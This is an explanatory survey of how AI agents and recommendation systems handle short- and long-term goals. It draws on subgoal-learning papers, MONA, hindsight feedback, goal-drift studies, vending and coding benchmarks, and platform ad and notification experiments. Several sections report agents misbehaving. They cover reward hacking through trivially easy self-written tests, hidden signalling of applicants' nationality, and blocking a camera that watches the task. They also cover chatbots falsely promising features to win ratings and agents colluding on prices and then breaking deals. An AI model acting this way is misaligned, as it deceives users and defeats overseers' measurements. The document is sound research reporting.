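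The timing of feedback also matters. Someone who rates advice immediately has to guess how it will turn out, but a month later they may know.

Other horizons come from the text the agent reads. Developers put standing instructions in a *system prompt*, which applies to the whole job, while a user may ask for something that takes one turn. The agent may write down a subgoal and follow it for several turns. None of this text specifies a discount factor γ, so calling one instruction "long-term" and another "short-term" is an interpretation. An agent that neglects the long-term instruction may be short-sighted, or it may have lost track of the instruction, misunderstood it or planned badly.

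### Agents that write down their subgoals

In *HiPER*, Peng, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained an agent that writes three things at every turn: whether to keep or switch its subgoal, the subgoal itself, and an action. If the task is to clean a cup and put it in a cabinet, the subgoals might be to find the cup, clean it and put it away. Without this structure, an agent may head for the cabinet before picking up the cup.

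A written subgoal works like an option, except that the agent can invent new subgoals instead of choosing from a fixed list. With a 7-billion-parameter model, HiPER completed 97.4% of tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household chores, and 83.3% in WebShop, a simulated shopping site. This was 6.6 and 8.3 percentage points higher than the best earlier method.

During training, the agent gets separate credit for its action, its choice of subgoal, and its decision to keep or switch subgoals. The credit for keeping or switching is based on comparing the estimated value of choosing a new subgoal with that of continuing the old one, much like the test for interrupting an option. Suppose these values are 0.7 for a new subgoal and 0.6 for the old one, and the agent currently switches 30% of the time in this situation. Switching then gets a credit of (1 − 0.3) × 0.1 = 0.07, and keeping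 the subgoal gets −0.3 × 0.1 = −0.03, so the agent becomes more likely to switch.

Both values count the same rewards with the same discount factor, and the value of continuing includes what happens after the subgoal ends. Different discount factors and missing exit values therefore cannot cause conflict between levels, but the agent can still handle its subgoals badly.

### Replacing a subgoal too soon

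In *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Stable Temporal Abstraction for Language Model Agents*, Hamidi, Cheng and colleagues (2026) trained HiPER on a much smaller model, Qwen3-0.6B. By the end of training in ALFWorld, the agent was replacing a subgoal it had set just one turn earlier on 55% of turns. Its subgoals lasted 1.7 turns on average, too short to coordinate a chore such as heating food, which requires finding an appliance, opening it, putting the food in and switching it on.

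The researchers added two small penalties to the credit for keeping or switching subgoals. The agent loses 0.1 if it replaces a subgoal after one turn, and 0.1 if it keeps one that has already lasted eight turns or more. They chose eight because an episode has at most 50 turns and solved ALFWorld tasks average about 5.6 subgoals, or about nine turns each.

With the penalties, premature switching fell to 7% of turns, and subgoals lasted four turns on average. The agent also kept outdated subgoals on fewer turns, 10% instead of 15%. The table shows success rates, with 95% confidence intervals for the differences.

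| Model and benchmark | HiPER | With penalties | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, ALFWorld | 83.3% | 91.4% | 8.1 (0.2 to 16.0) |
| Qwen3-0.6B, WebShop | 61.4% | 69.3% | 7.9 (0.7 to 15.1) |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, ALFWorld | 28.6% | 52.1% | 23.5 (10.4 to 36.6) |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, WebShop | 1.8% | 17.6% | 15.8 (6.3 to 25.4) |

Each average comes from only three training runs, so the intervals are wide. These figures also use the best version saved during each run. At the end of training, the first comparison was 81.5% against 89.3%, and the interval for the difference, −0.3 to 15.9 points, just includes zero. The second model also improved, which makes a chance result less likely, but it remained weak and never completed a heating task.

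Most of the benefit seems to come from the penalty on early switching, which by itself raised ALFWorld success to 89.2%. The penalty on outdated subgoals alone gave 84.1%, about the same as HiPER. Three runs are too few to show whether using both penalties is better than using only the one on early switching.

More persistence isn't always better, as the results for different penalties show.

| Penalty | Premature switches | ALFWorld success |
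|---|---|---|
| 0 | 55% | 83.3% |
| 0.025 | 32% | 87.2% |
| 0.05 | 18% | 90.1% |
| 0.1 | 7% | 91.4% |
| 0.2 | 5% | 90.9% |
| 0.4 | 2% | 87.5% |

Hamidi and colleagues used these ALFWorld results to choose the penalty of 0.1, so the 91.4% may be slightly too high. They used the same value for WebShop and the second model. They also turned off two penalties that HiPER itself can apply to the decision to keep a subgoal, and a carefully tuned HiPER might do better than the version they tested.

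The penalties affected only how long the agent kept a subgoal, not its horizon. Both versions had the same rewards and discount factor, and they learned the value of each state in the same way. Although the original agent's subgoals rarely lasted beyond the next turn, it was no more short-sighted than the version with penalties.

The size of the penalty suggests that the agent may instead have been switching because its value estimates were too rough for it to judge when to stop. Before applying the penalty, the training method rescales the credit for keeping and switching to have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one over each batch of experience, and the penalty is a tenth of that standard deviation. If the agent had had a strong and consistent reason to switch, such a small penalty should have made little difference, but it eliminated most of the premature switches over 150 updates.

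This would also explain why the result doesn't contradict the theorem that an agent loses nothing by reconsidering an option at every step. The theorem assumes the agent knows what its options are worth. Liu and Jing's small agents also learned better when they committed to their subtasks during training.

### Training one step at a time

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, shortened the agent's horizon to prevent *reward hacking*, in which an agent earns a high reward in a way its designer would reject. Some hacks need several steps, with an early action setting up a later reward. Their method, "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", trains each action only on its own reward, as if γ were 0. To keep the agent useful for long tasks, an overseer judges how much each action will help later and includes that judgement in the action's reward.

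In one software-testing task, an agent based on Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash first writes ten test cases for a programming problem. Another language model scores these for validity and correctness, but not for how much of the problem they cover. The agent then writes a program and gets a score based on the share of its own tests that the program passes.

An agent that looks two steps ahead has a reason to write easy tests. Suppose the scores are as follows.

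| | Thorough tests | Easy tests |
|---|---|---|
| Score for the tests | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Score for the program | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| Total | 1.50 | 1.85 |

An agent that counts only the first score when it writes its tests should write thorough ones. If it also counts the second score, at any γ above 0.125, it should write easy ones, because the longer horizon creates a new subgoal of making the later assessment easy.

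Agents trained by ordinary reinforcement learning found this strategy. For example, they wrote tests that all had the same correct answer, so a trivial program could pass them. Their measured reward was high, but their programs did badly on a separate set of good tests. MONA agents got a lower measured reward but wrote better programs. The researchers trained ten agents with each method, using the same rewards. The methods differed only in whether the reward for the program also affected how the agent learned to write tests.

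This experiment does test the effect of the horizon, and shortening the horizon removed the conflict between writing good tests and scoring well. But the long horizon did harm only because the final reward was flawed. If the separate tests had determined its score, an agent that looked ahead would have had a reason to write tests that helped it find mistakes.

The same thing happened in a loan task, where the agent rewrites an application to remove the applicant's nationality, then decides from the new text alone whether to grant the loan. In the invented data, nationality always predicts the correct answer, while the applicant's cash flow predicts it only 70% of the time. Agents given ordinary training learned to signal nationality through the tone of the rewrite. One described an English applicant's finances more doubtfully than a Welsh applicant's identical finances. MONA agents didn't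 learn to do this.

The researchers tried horizons of many lengths in a third task, a small grid world. The agent has to push one block into a hole, but it can collect a second reward if it first uses a block to obstruct the camera that watches the hole. With accurate approval from the overseer, an agent with a one-step horizon did the task properly, and agents with long horizons blocked the camera. When the approval was less accurate, one step was too short, and the agent needed a somewhat longer horizon to do the task at all. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) reproduced the main result, with no camera-blocking under MONA.

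### What the shorter horizon costs

MONA will almost always do worse than ordinary reinforcement learning by the measure used in training, because it doesn't try to maximise total reward. This helped in the software task, where the total was misleading, but it would be a disadvantage if the total were accurate and the best strategy were one no overseer would think of. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move by the Go program AlphaGo that expert players at first took for a mistake. MONA would have had difficulty learning that move, because the overseer would have had to approve of it in advance.

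They therefore see a trade-off between finding surprising good strategies and avoiding surprising bad ones. They didn't recommend the method for the systems of 2025, but they expected it to become useful when people can no longer judge from an agent's results what it is doing.

MONA also does not prevent hacks that take only one step. In the software task, an agent could still write a program that recognises the test cases and prints the expected answers. Training with a short horizon does not guarantee that an agent will think only one step ahead, either. Language models learn to predict one token at a time, yet they write coherent paragraphs. Farquhar and colleagues point out that a model might also have learned a tendency to pursue long-term hacks from another part of its training. MONA removes the reward for such plans, but not necessarily the ability or inclination to make them.

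### Feedback before and after the consequences

MONA relies on an overseer who can judge an action before its results are known. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when that judgement is poor.

Researchers trained chatbots to advise shoppers. The usual training method, *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, trains a model to give answers that people rate highly. If customers rate the conversation before their purchase arrives, a chatbot can earn high ratings by raising their hopes. When one customer wanted a television with 8K resolution, the chatbot trained on immediate ratings said that two of the three models had it, although none did. As training continued, customers' satisfaction rose but the real value of their purchases fell.

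In the alternative method, a language model simulates what happens after the purchase, and the evaluator sees the simulation before giving a rating. For both methods, the evaluator during training was a language model playing the customer. Liang and colleagues then tested the two chatbots on 200 people, who each had a requirement to meet and could buy one of several products or nothing.

| | Immediate feedback | Hindsight feedback |
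|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True value of the decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Share who regretted their decision | 64% | 23% |

The true value is −1 for buying a product that doesn't meet the requirement and 0 for buying nothing. For a suitable product, it is the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid, so the highest possible value is 1.

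In Liang and colleagues' mathematical model, this conflict comes from what the customer believes, although it looks like one between a short-term goal of pleasing her now and a long-term goal of helping her make a good purchase. Both kinds of feedback estimate her discounted rewards over the same future period and differ only in what the evaluator believes. A more patient customer would still believe that the television had 8K resolution and would give the same misleading rating, but accurate information would remove the conflict.

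Farquhar and colleagues consider hindsight the riskier choice for very capable systems, because if approval depends on what actually happens, an agent again has a reason to influence what happens, and multi-step hacks can return. They showed this in the loan task by having a second, unchanging model make the decision and using the result to approve or reject the first step. The agent still learned from a single step, but it went back to hinting at the applicant's nationality.

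The two results are compatible because waiting for the consequences helps if the evaluator can tell good consequences from bad ones. In the shop, the outcome was a good measure of what the customer wanted, and the customer's prediction was a bad one. In the loan task, the score rewarded what the designers wanted to prevent.

### When a temporary goal outlasts its purpose

An agent may also be told to pursue a subgoal for a while and then return to its main goal. *Goal drift* is an agent's tendency to depart from its original goal as it works. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) measured it in *Technical Report* with a simulated investment fund, where the agent trades shares every quarter.

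In one version, the system prompt makes low carbon emissions the main goal but tells the agent to maximise profit first, until the fund reaches a certain size. The agent then has to notice that the fund is large enough, sell its high-emission shares and buy low-emission ones. The two goals require different shares, so no portfolio is best for both, but the agent can satisfy both by following the instructed order.

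All four models tested drifted more when the profit phase was longer. GPT-4o mini drifted considerably after 16 quarters. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best of them, never bought the wrong shares in 240 runs, and even after 64 quarters it only occasionally failed to sell some old ones. The models generally failed to sell old shares more often than they bought the wrong ones.

Arike and colleagues tested whether the agents drifted because the instruction was far back in their context. They replaced the profit phase with a meaningless message of the same length, and drift was mostly much lower. They then kept the phase but replaced the agent's own past replies with random text, and drift increased with the number of replies. They conclude that the agents more likely drifted because they imitated their apparent past behaviour than because the instruction was distant, though most of the correlations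 behind this weren't statistically significant.

*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the work with newer models from 2025, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. When the agents received emails and news reports urging them to focus on emissions instead of profit, they kept to their assigned goal for all 30 quarters, apart from small fluctuations.

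The newer models did less well when they took over from a weaker agent. The researchers let GPT-4o mini run the fund until it had drifted, then gave its full history to another model for ten more quarters. Several of the newer models continued to drift. In the hardest version, which included a 32-quarter temporary goal, only GPT-5.1 consistently returned to the right portfolio. Most of the others recognised the correct goal and invested new money accordingly but kept the old shares.

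A short horizon is a poor explanation for this, because the same model with the same main goal behaved well when it had run the fund from the start and badly when it inherited someone else's history. The history may not be the only cause, though, since a model that takes over a badly invested fund also has to sell shares, which it never had to do in the first test.

Unclear instructions explain part of the problem. GPT-5-mini drifted when the system prompt didn't state that the agent must use the whole budget, including money already invested in shares, but stopped drifting when the prompt did. In a second simulation, where agents ranked patients in an emergency room queue, most models recovered from an inherited history. Menon and colleagues think this may be because sorting a queue is simpler than managing a fund.

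Another experiment directly tested a standing instruction against a present request. The system prompt told the agent to maximise profit, and the user's next message told it to minimise emissions. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini followed the system prompt every time, while the Gemini models usually followed the user. But both instructions applied to the same ten quarters, so the agents were choosing whom to obey, not between a near goal and a distant one. Obedience to the system prompt was also a poor predictor of resistance to drift. Qwen3-235B obeyed the system prompt more often than most models but still adopted bad behaviour from an inherited history.

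The results show that a subgoal can persist after it has stopped being useful, but not that a difference in time horizons causes this, because neither study varied how far ahead the agents looked. Arike and colleagues varied how long an agent had already pursued a subgoal.

### Running a business for a year

Agents in these simulations usually had to choose between two opposed goals. A business, by contrast, has one overall goal, but spending on stock or cutting prices today affects what the owner can do weeks later. *Vending-Bench* (2025) tested how agents handle this with a simulated vending machine. Each task was simple, such as ordering goods or setting a price, but the agents' performance often deteriorated over long runs.

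Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* page describes a later version that lasts a simulated year and adds complications such as dishonest suppliers. The final score is the average of five runs. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports on another version, in which Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 competed with machines on the same busy street. The agents could email each other and began to coordinate their prices. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price, then sold below it. Claude Opus 5 did best, ending the year with $11,182 on average.

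Breaking a deal to keep prices high can be a sign of a short horizon. Suppose two sellers each earn 5 a day if they keep the deal. If one undercuts the other, it earns 9 on the first day, but both earn 3 a day after that. With a daily discount factor γ, keeping the deal is worth 5/(1−γ) and breaking it is worth 9 + 3γ/(1−γ), so a seller should keep it if γ is above 2/3, which corresponds to an effective horizon of three days.

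A far-sighted agent would also undercut its rivals if it expected them to do so first, or if it had proposed the deal only to make them raise their prices. An agent might also lose track of an agreement among many other emails. The result of the contest doesn't show which explanation is correct, because all the agents had the same year to run their businesses and nobody varied how much the future counted.

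Final balances generally have this weakness. *AutoVend* (2026), a newer test in which agents run several vending sites, points out that the outcome alone reveals little about why an agent did well or badly, and mentions other new tests that trace gains and losses to particular actions. Even those tests wouldn't show whether an agent's time horizon caused its actions. An agent that runs out of stock may have cared too little about next week, or it may have cared but miscalculated. To separate the two, researchers could tell some agents that the business will close in a month and others that it will run for a year, then compare their decisions over the first month.

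### Extending the same code again and again

Software development can create a similar tension between finishing the current task and making later ones easier. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 36 problems, divided into a total of 196 stages. At each stage, the agent receives new requirements and has to extend the code it wrote earlier.

In one problem, the agent first writes a program that searches Python files. The program must also support JavaScript and C++ in the next stage, and Go, Rust and Java in the last. An agent that builds the rules of Python into every part of its first program finishes that stage easily but has to rewrite much of the code later. A more flexible design takes more thought at first but makes each new language easy to add.

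The best of the 15 models, GPT-5.5, passed 14.8% of the stages, and none solved a whole problem. A stage counts as passed only if the program also passes all the tests from earlier stages, so one early mistake can make every later stage fail. GPT-5.5 passed 28.1% of the stages when only the tests for new requirements were counted.

The researchers also measured how the code changed. They weighted each function by multiplying its number of independent paths by the square root of its number of lines. They then calculated *erosion*, the share of the total weight in functions with more than ten paths. Suppose a program has one large function with 20 paths and 100 lines (weight 200) and ten small functions with 4 paths and 25 lines each (weight 20 each). Its erosion is 50%. If the agent adds a feature by expanding the large function to 30 paths and 144 lines, erosion rises to 64%. If it adds five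 more small functions instead, erosion falls to 40%.

The agents' code became more eroded in 77% of the attempts. It was twice as eroded as the code in 473 human-written projects, which also deteriorated less often.

This test comes closest of the long-running ones to a conflict between horizons, since a shortcut that helps at one stage does harm at the next. But the agents didn't know what later stages would require, and the standard prompt asked them only to solve the current stage and keep track of the software their program depends on. They may have neglected later stages because their goal didn't include them. They also started each stage without a record of earlier conversations, so they had to infer the reasons for their own design from the code.

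Orlanski and colleagues then tried prompts that asked for good code. These made the first version less eroded and up to about a third less repetitive, but the code deteriorated just as fast afterwards. The prompts also raised the cost of each stage by 12% and lowered the share of correct solutions by 2.3 percentage points. If the agents could keep the code in order and only lacked a reason to, the prompts should have slowed the decline. They didn't, which suggests that the agents have weak design skills, although asking for good code now is not quite the same as asking agents to prepare for later changes.

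A more direct experiment would tell some agents at the first stage that five more languages are coming. If those agents chose the flexible design, the others had only lacked information. If they still took the shortcut, the researchers could show them both designs and ask which would be easier to extend. A wrong answer would point to a planning problem. If an agent answered correctly, it either gave too little weight to the later stages or couldn't build the design it recommended.

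## Studies of deployed systems

Companies that run search engines, social networks and streaming services usually choose measures that each cover a certain period, rather than setting one discount factor for a whole product. In *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024) drew on a workshop with staff from seven platforms and distinguished four levels.

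| What the measure decides | Typical measure | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Which items a user sees first | predicted chance of a click | immediate |
| Whether to launch a change | clicks, views, quality scores | 1–2 weeks |
| Whether a team has met its goal | difference from users who never got the team's changes | 6–12 months |
| Whether the company is doing well | daily users, revenue | a quarter or a year |

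A change that raises clicks for two weeks but drives people away over a year passes the launch test even though it works against the company's own goal. The problem resembles the subtask "leave the room", where scoring stopped once the agent reached the door. Longer tests would help, but *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports that a typical experiment lasts between three days and three months.

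### Advertisements that users learn to ignore

Suppose a search page shows two advertisements and users click each one 5% of the time, which gives 0.10 clicks per search. Adding a third raises this to 0.15. But if the third is poor, users may come to expect poor advertisements and click less often. If they click each one only 3% of the time, the three together get 0.09 clicks per search. The third advertisement would then increase clicks in a short experiment but reduce them in a long one.

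Google calls this kind of learning *ads blindness*. It is hard to measure because showing more advertisements also changes the number of clicks directly, and that effect is larger and varies over time. *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) describes Google's solution. Google showed two random groups of users different advertisements for months, then showed both groups the same ones. Any remaining difference in clicks had to come from what the users had learned.

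To follow users' learning as it happened, Hohnhold and O'Brien (2015), in *Focus on the Long-Term*, also gave the new treatment to a third group, which they drew afresh every day from people who otherwise saw the normal page. On any given day, this group and the long-exposed group saw the same kind of page but had different histories. Users' willingness to click moved gradually towards a new level, and most studies needed about three months of treatment. They reported that this willingness depended on the quality of the advertisements that users had seen or clicked before.

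Google halved the number of advertisements on its mobile search pages over two years, which Hohnhold and colleagues say was good for both users and the business. The short-term measure was advertising income during a test, and the long-term aim was income from users who still trusted the advertisements. Optimising for income during the test would have created the subgoal of filling more of the page with advertisements. Since showing fewer served both users and the business, the conflict came from the time horizon. Google could keep the same goal and count its consequences over a longer period.

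The music service Pandora is a less clear case. *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising* (Goli, Huang and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised experiment with almost 35 million listeners. For 21 months, nine groups heard different numbers of advertisements, and a larger control group heard the usual number.

| Group | Advertisements per hour | Hours of listening in the final month (control = 100) |
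|---|---|---|
| Fewest advertisements | 2.7 | 101.8 |
| Control | 3.6 | 100 |
| Most advertisements | 5.0 | 97.1 |

A 1% increase in advertising reduced listening by about 0.02% at first and by 0.07% by the end. The effect levelled off only after 12 to 15 months, so a one-month test would have missed about two thirds of the eventual reduction.

Even so, the group with the most advertisements heard 38% more of them per hour and listened only 2.9% less, so it heard about a third more in total. More advertising also led more people to pay for the version without advertisements. A longer horizon makes extra advertising look worse here, but doesn't make it unprofitable. If Pandora also values a large audience for its own sake, it has to trade audience size against revenue whatever horizon it chooses.

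An average over active listeners also leaves out the people who stopped using Pandora altogether, who accounted for about 40% of the lost listening. *Efficient Multi-Cohort Inference for Long-Term Effects and Lifetime Value in A/B Testing* (2026) describes the same problem with clicks. If 1,000 users click ten advertisements each and 100 of them leave, the average per active user can stay at ten while the total falls from 10,000 to 9,000.

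Advertising may sometimes do users little harm. In *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2024) used a nine-year experiment on Facebook to estimate how much ads reduce the service's value to users. They ruled out a median loss of more than 10% of the median value.

### Notifications and recommendations

Data scientists at Facebook sent one group of users only a few notifications, choosing the most relevant, and ran the experiment for a year. According to *Analytics at Meta* (2023), these users visited less at first, but their visits slowly recovered and ended up higher than under the usual policy. Their satisfaction also rose. A short test that measured visits would have encouraged the subgoal of interrupting people more often, because a notification that brings someone back to the app counts as a success even if it annoys them. That subgoal conflicted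 with the long-term goal of keeping people satisfied and using the app.

Instagram sent some of the excess notifications because its measure, predicted clicks, included visits that would have happened anyway. A longer time horizon wouldn't have corrected this. Suppose one person opens Instagram on 85% of days without a notification and on 87% with one, while another opens it on 10% and 25%. The first person is more likely to click, but a notification makes more difference to the second. Meta (2022) reports that when Instagram chose notifications by this difference instead of by predicted clicks, it sent far fewer and saw no decline in engagement.

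Instagram later added a penalty for repetitive notifications. Meta's *A New Ranking Framework for Better Notification Quality on Instagram* (2025) reports that the penalty reduced the number of notifications sent each day and raised the share that people clicked. That share can rise just because a company stops sending the notifications people are least likely to click, so the result is weak evidence about long-term use.

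Recommendations and search results can show the same reversal. Cunningham and colleagues describe the first two cases below and Sigerson and colleagues the third.

| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook removed some quality scores from its ranking for a random group | 0.4% more views after a month | less activity after two years |
| YouTube ranked "trashy" videos lower | 0.5% less watch time after three weeks | more watch time after three months |
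| Bing deliberately gave less relevant search results | users put more effort into rewording their searches | users came back less often |

In the Facebook experiment, the most important quality scores were those that penalised clickbait and pages that exist mainly to show advertisements. A ranking system that optimised for views in the first month would therefore have promoted such pages. Keeping the quality scores reduced activity at first but increased it in the long run, so one policy could serve the long-term aim with little short-term loss.

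Short-term and long-term results conflict only in exceptional cases. Ranking posts by the immediate reactions they are likely to get usually brings people back. Over three months, people whose feeds showed the newest posts first spent 20% less time on Facebook and 10% less on Instagram than people whose feeds were ranked mainly by predicted engagement. The 26 experts whom Sigerson and colleagues consulted mostly agreed that an effect rarely changes direction over time, and thought published work exaggerates the problem because reversals make interesting stories. In 200 experiments at Netflix, the results after two weeks and after two months would have led to the same decision 95% of the time.

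One decision in twenty would still be different, which is 500 a year for a company that runs 10,000 experiments. Two months is also too short to reveal reversals like Facebook's. Companies tend to stop experiments with large harmful effects early and save long ones for important changes, so nobody has a representative sample.

### Predicting a slow outcome from quick signals

Companies can't wait a year before each decision, so they use *surrogate measures*, which predict a slow outcome from quick signals. A *surrogate index* combines several signals into one prediction. A simpler kind, the *autosurrogate*, uses an early measurement of the outcome itself, such as this week's visits to predict visits in six months. Sigerson and colleagues report that more elaborate measures often struggle to beat the autosurrogate.

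Like an exit value, a surrogate adds an estimate of what happens after the experiment ends, so a short test can serve a long-term aim. Google built one from its advertising studies by including ad quality, which predicted how users' willingness to click would change.

A surrogate gives the right answer only if the quick signals capture every route by which the change affects the slow outcome, and the relationship between the signals and the outcome is causal and still holds for the new change. Relationships found in ordinary usage records often fail the second condition. People with plenty of free time visit more this week and also more in six months, but persuading a busy person to visit this week doesn't give them more free time later.

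Past experiments are a better source, although chance can mislead there too. Suppose a company splits its users into random groups many times and changes nothing. Groups that happen to contain more active people will score higher on both the short-term and the long-term measure. A naive comparison across these groups would show a strong relationship between the two measures, even though there was no effect.

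A surrogate can also stop working because someone optimises it. One workshop participant described a company that finds a link between engagement on day 7 and engagement on day 60, then sends notifications every seven days. Suppose that in earlier experiments, each extra 1% of users who returned on day 7 went with an extra 0.5% on day 60. If the notification brings back 4% more users on day 7, this relationship implies 2% more on day 60. But it came from users who returned because they liked the product, not because they were notified. If the notifications annoy users, the true effect on day 60 may be negative. Statisticians call such a reversal the *surrogate paradox*.

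The link between the surrogate and the long-term outcome was real until the company began to act on it, so collecting more data from before then doesn't help. The estimate may also look very precise, because the usual margin of error is calculated as if the link still holds. Sigerson and colleagues conclude that a company can check a surrogate only by running some long experiments, preferably on the same kind of change.

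### When users have inconsistent preferences

The studies above attribute the problem to what the system measures. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) instead attributes it to users wanting inconsistent things. The platform it describes is meant to make its users happy, but it is built on the assumption that people who stay longer are happier.

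In their model, a user looks at one item after another. A reflective part of the user wants to see more after each item with probability q, until it has had enough. An impulsive part continues to the next item with probability p, whatever the reflective part wants. Each item is worth v on average while the reflective part is still interested and nothing afterwards, and the time it takes would be worth W elsewhere. The expected number of items is

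1/(1−q) + p/(1−p),

and the session's net value to the user is

(v−W)/(1−q) − pW/(1−p).

The first term in each formula covers the items the user wanted, and the second covers the rest. With v = 3 and W = 1, the formulas give the following results for different kinds of content.

| Content | q | p | Items per visit | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.5 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Holds the user's interest for longer | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
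| Harder to stop watching | 0.5 | 0.75 | 5 | 1 |
| Harder still | 0.5 | 0.8 | 6 | 0 |
| Hardest | 0.5 | 0.9 | the user stays away | 0 |

A platform that records only the length of visits can't distinguish between the cases in the second and third rows. If it can make its content harder to stop watching but not more interesting, it will raise p to 0.8, where visits are longest and worth nothing to the user. If it raises p one step further, the user suddenly quits.

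A longer horizon doesn't solve this problem. At p = 0.8, the user is just willing to keep coming back, so a platform that added up visits over many years would make the same choice. This is the main difference from the Facebook and YouTube experiments, where the long-term measure eventually favoured the better policy.

Kleinberg and colleagues suggest several kinds of data that would show whether users have this conflict. A platform could ask users how long they wanted to stay and compare that with how long they stayed. If users wanted to see two items but saw five, the three extra items imply p = 0.75. The platform could also ask users how satisfied they were after visits of different lengths. In the model, satisfaction eventually falls with length if p is greater than q, and rises if q is greater.

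Another test is to insert a pause. People who are still interested will carry on, while those continuing only on impulse will often leave. Longer visits by fewer people are also a warning sign, because those with better things to do leave first. For example, someone whose time is worth 1.5 per item would stay away at p = 0.75 but would visit at p = 0.

If users are consistent and the platform's measure merely covers too short a period, people should instead stay about as long as they intended, and a pause should change little. Their use should fall over the following months as they learn that the service is poor, so measuring for longer should reveal the problem. Facebook's experiment with notifications fits this explanation better, because satisfaction and use both ended up higher. But both explanations can be true of the same platform, and most of the long experiments recorded what people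 did without asking what they had wanted.

Regret alone doesn't show that someone has inconsistent preferences either. A person who clicks on a misleading headline may regret it because they had a false belief about the article, like the shopper whose chatbot promised an 8K television. An accurate description beforehand would stop that person from clicking, but someone with inconsistent preferences might click anyway.

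### Coding assistants

A software team can quickly measure how much code it produces, but its longer-term goal is code that people can still understand and change. Two studies compared projects on the code-sharing site GitHub before and after they adopted AI tools. To account for general trends, the studies also tracked similar projects without the tools over the same months.

*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) studied 806 projects that adopted Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, and 1,380 comparison projects. *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (Agarwal, He and Vasilescu, 2026) studied agents that submit whole changes for approval. It separated 401 projects with no sign of earlier AI tools from 117 that had already used an AI code editor. Both studies counted warnings from software that looks for likely faults, and used a complexity score to estimate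 how hard the code is to follow.

| Projects | Lines added per month | Warnings | Complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopted Cursor | +29% | +30% | +42% |
| Adopted agents, no earlier AI tools | +77% | +18% | +35% |
| Adopted agents after an AI editor | −6% (not significant) | +19% (not significant) | +43% |

Projects that adopted Cursor added three to five times as many lines in the first month, but the gain disappeared after two months, while the extra warnings and complexity remained. Projects that adopted agents without having used AI tools before were still adding more code six months later.

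He and colleagues also found that rising complexity led projects to add less code later. This looks like a conflict between horizons, in which working quickly now slows later work. But they estimate that complexity would have to rise by about 300% to cancel the gain from Cursor, far more than it did. They suggest that many developers also lost enthusiasm and stopped using the tool. Output remained higher in months when developers were still changing Cursor's settings.

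Part of the rise in complexity also comes from the programs growing, because larger programs tend to be more complex. After adjusting for size and other changes in the projects, He and colleagues attribute an increase of about 9% to Cursor itself. In the projects that had already used an AI editor, Agarwal and colleagues found a significant rise in complexity two months before the first agent was introduced, so agents can't have caused all of the rise.

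It is also uncertain whether a worse score makes code harder to maintain. *Echoes of AI* (2025) describes a randomised trial in which developers changed code that other people had written with or without AI assistance. The trial found no reliable evidence that the AI-assisted code took more or less effort to change. AI-assisted code written by habitual AI users scored slightly higher for quality after the changes.

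Giving agents written instructions may serve both aims. In *A Few Pages of Markdown*, Denisov-Blanch, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the projects that had adopted agents, checking which had files that tell an AI tool how to work on the code, such as by setting out the team's coding standards. The number of saved changes rose by 28–38% with or without such files. Among projects with no earlier AI tools, however, complexity rose by 27% in those that had the files and by 53% in those that didn't. Careful teams may be more likely to write instructions, so only an experiment that assigned the files at random could show that the files caused the difference.

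If the files did help, a different time horizon would be an unlikely explanation. The files describe what the team wants, and the agent may have lacked that information rather than concern for later work. In SlopCodeBench, by contrast, asking for good code improved the first version but didn't slow the later decline.

### Why field studies can't reveal an agent's goals

None of these studies varied a system's time horizon. In the advertising experiments, the researchers decided how many advertisements people saw and measured their responses. The results show which policy a system would choose if it optimised clicks over a given period, but not that any system had formed a goal of displaying more advertisements. At a large company, that subgoal may exist only in the rules managers use to approve changes, while the ranking program predicts clicks.

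A coding agent's goals are equally hard to infer from a project's history. The researchers counted lines and warnings, but developers chose what to ask the agent for and which changes to accept. The agent's immediate subgoal may have been to get each change accepted. The record would look the same whether the agent left complicated code behind because it gave no weight to later work, because it failed to foresee the difficulty, or because a developer wanted a quick fix.

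These explanations predict the same results for everything the studies measured, so better statistics can't separate them. Researchers would have to experiment on the agent, varying how long it expects a project to last and checking whether it can foresee problems. They could do this with the vending-machine and SlopCodeBench agents.

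## Ways to design an agent with goals at several horizons

An agent that chooses between work and play can end up playing forever while always planning to start work the next day. Designers can prevent this in several ways, but each has a drawback. The table shows what the agent does under each design when each step is one day. The values use the original discount factors, 0.5 for play and 0.9 for work, and count from the first day.

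| Design | What the agent does | Play | Work | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights again every day | always plays | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| γ = 0.9 for both goals | always plays | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Strict priority for work | always works | 0 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Work must be worth at least 2.7, counted from the first day | plays once, then works | 0.50 | 2.70 | 3.20 |
| The same limit, restarted every day | always plays | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
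| Commitment for ten days at a time | plays one day in ten | 0.50 | 2.54 | 3.04 |
| Historical discounting, η = 0.95 | plays once, then works | 0.50 | 2.70 | 3.20 |
| Average reward for both goals | always plays | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |

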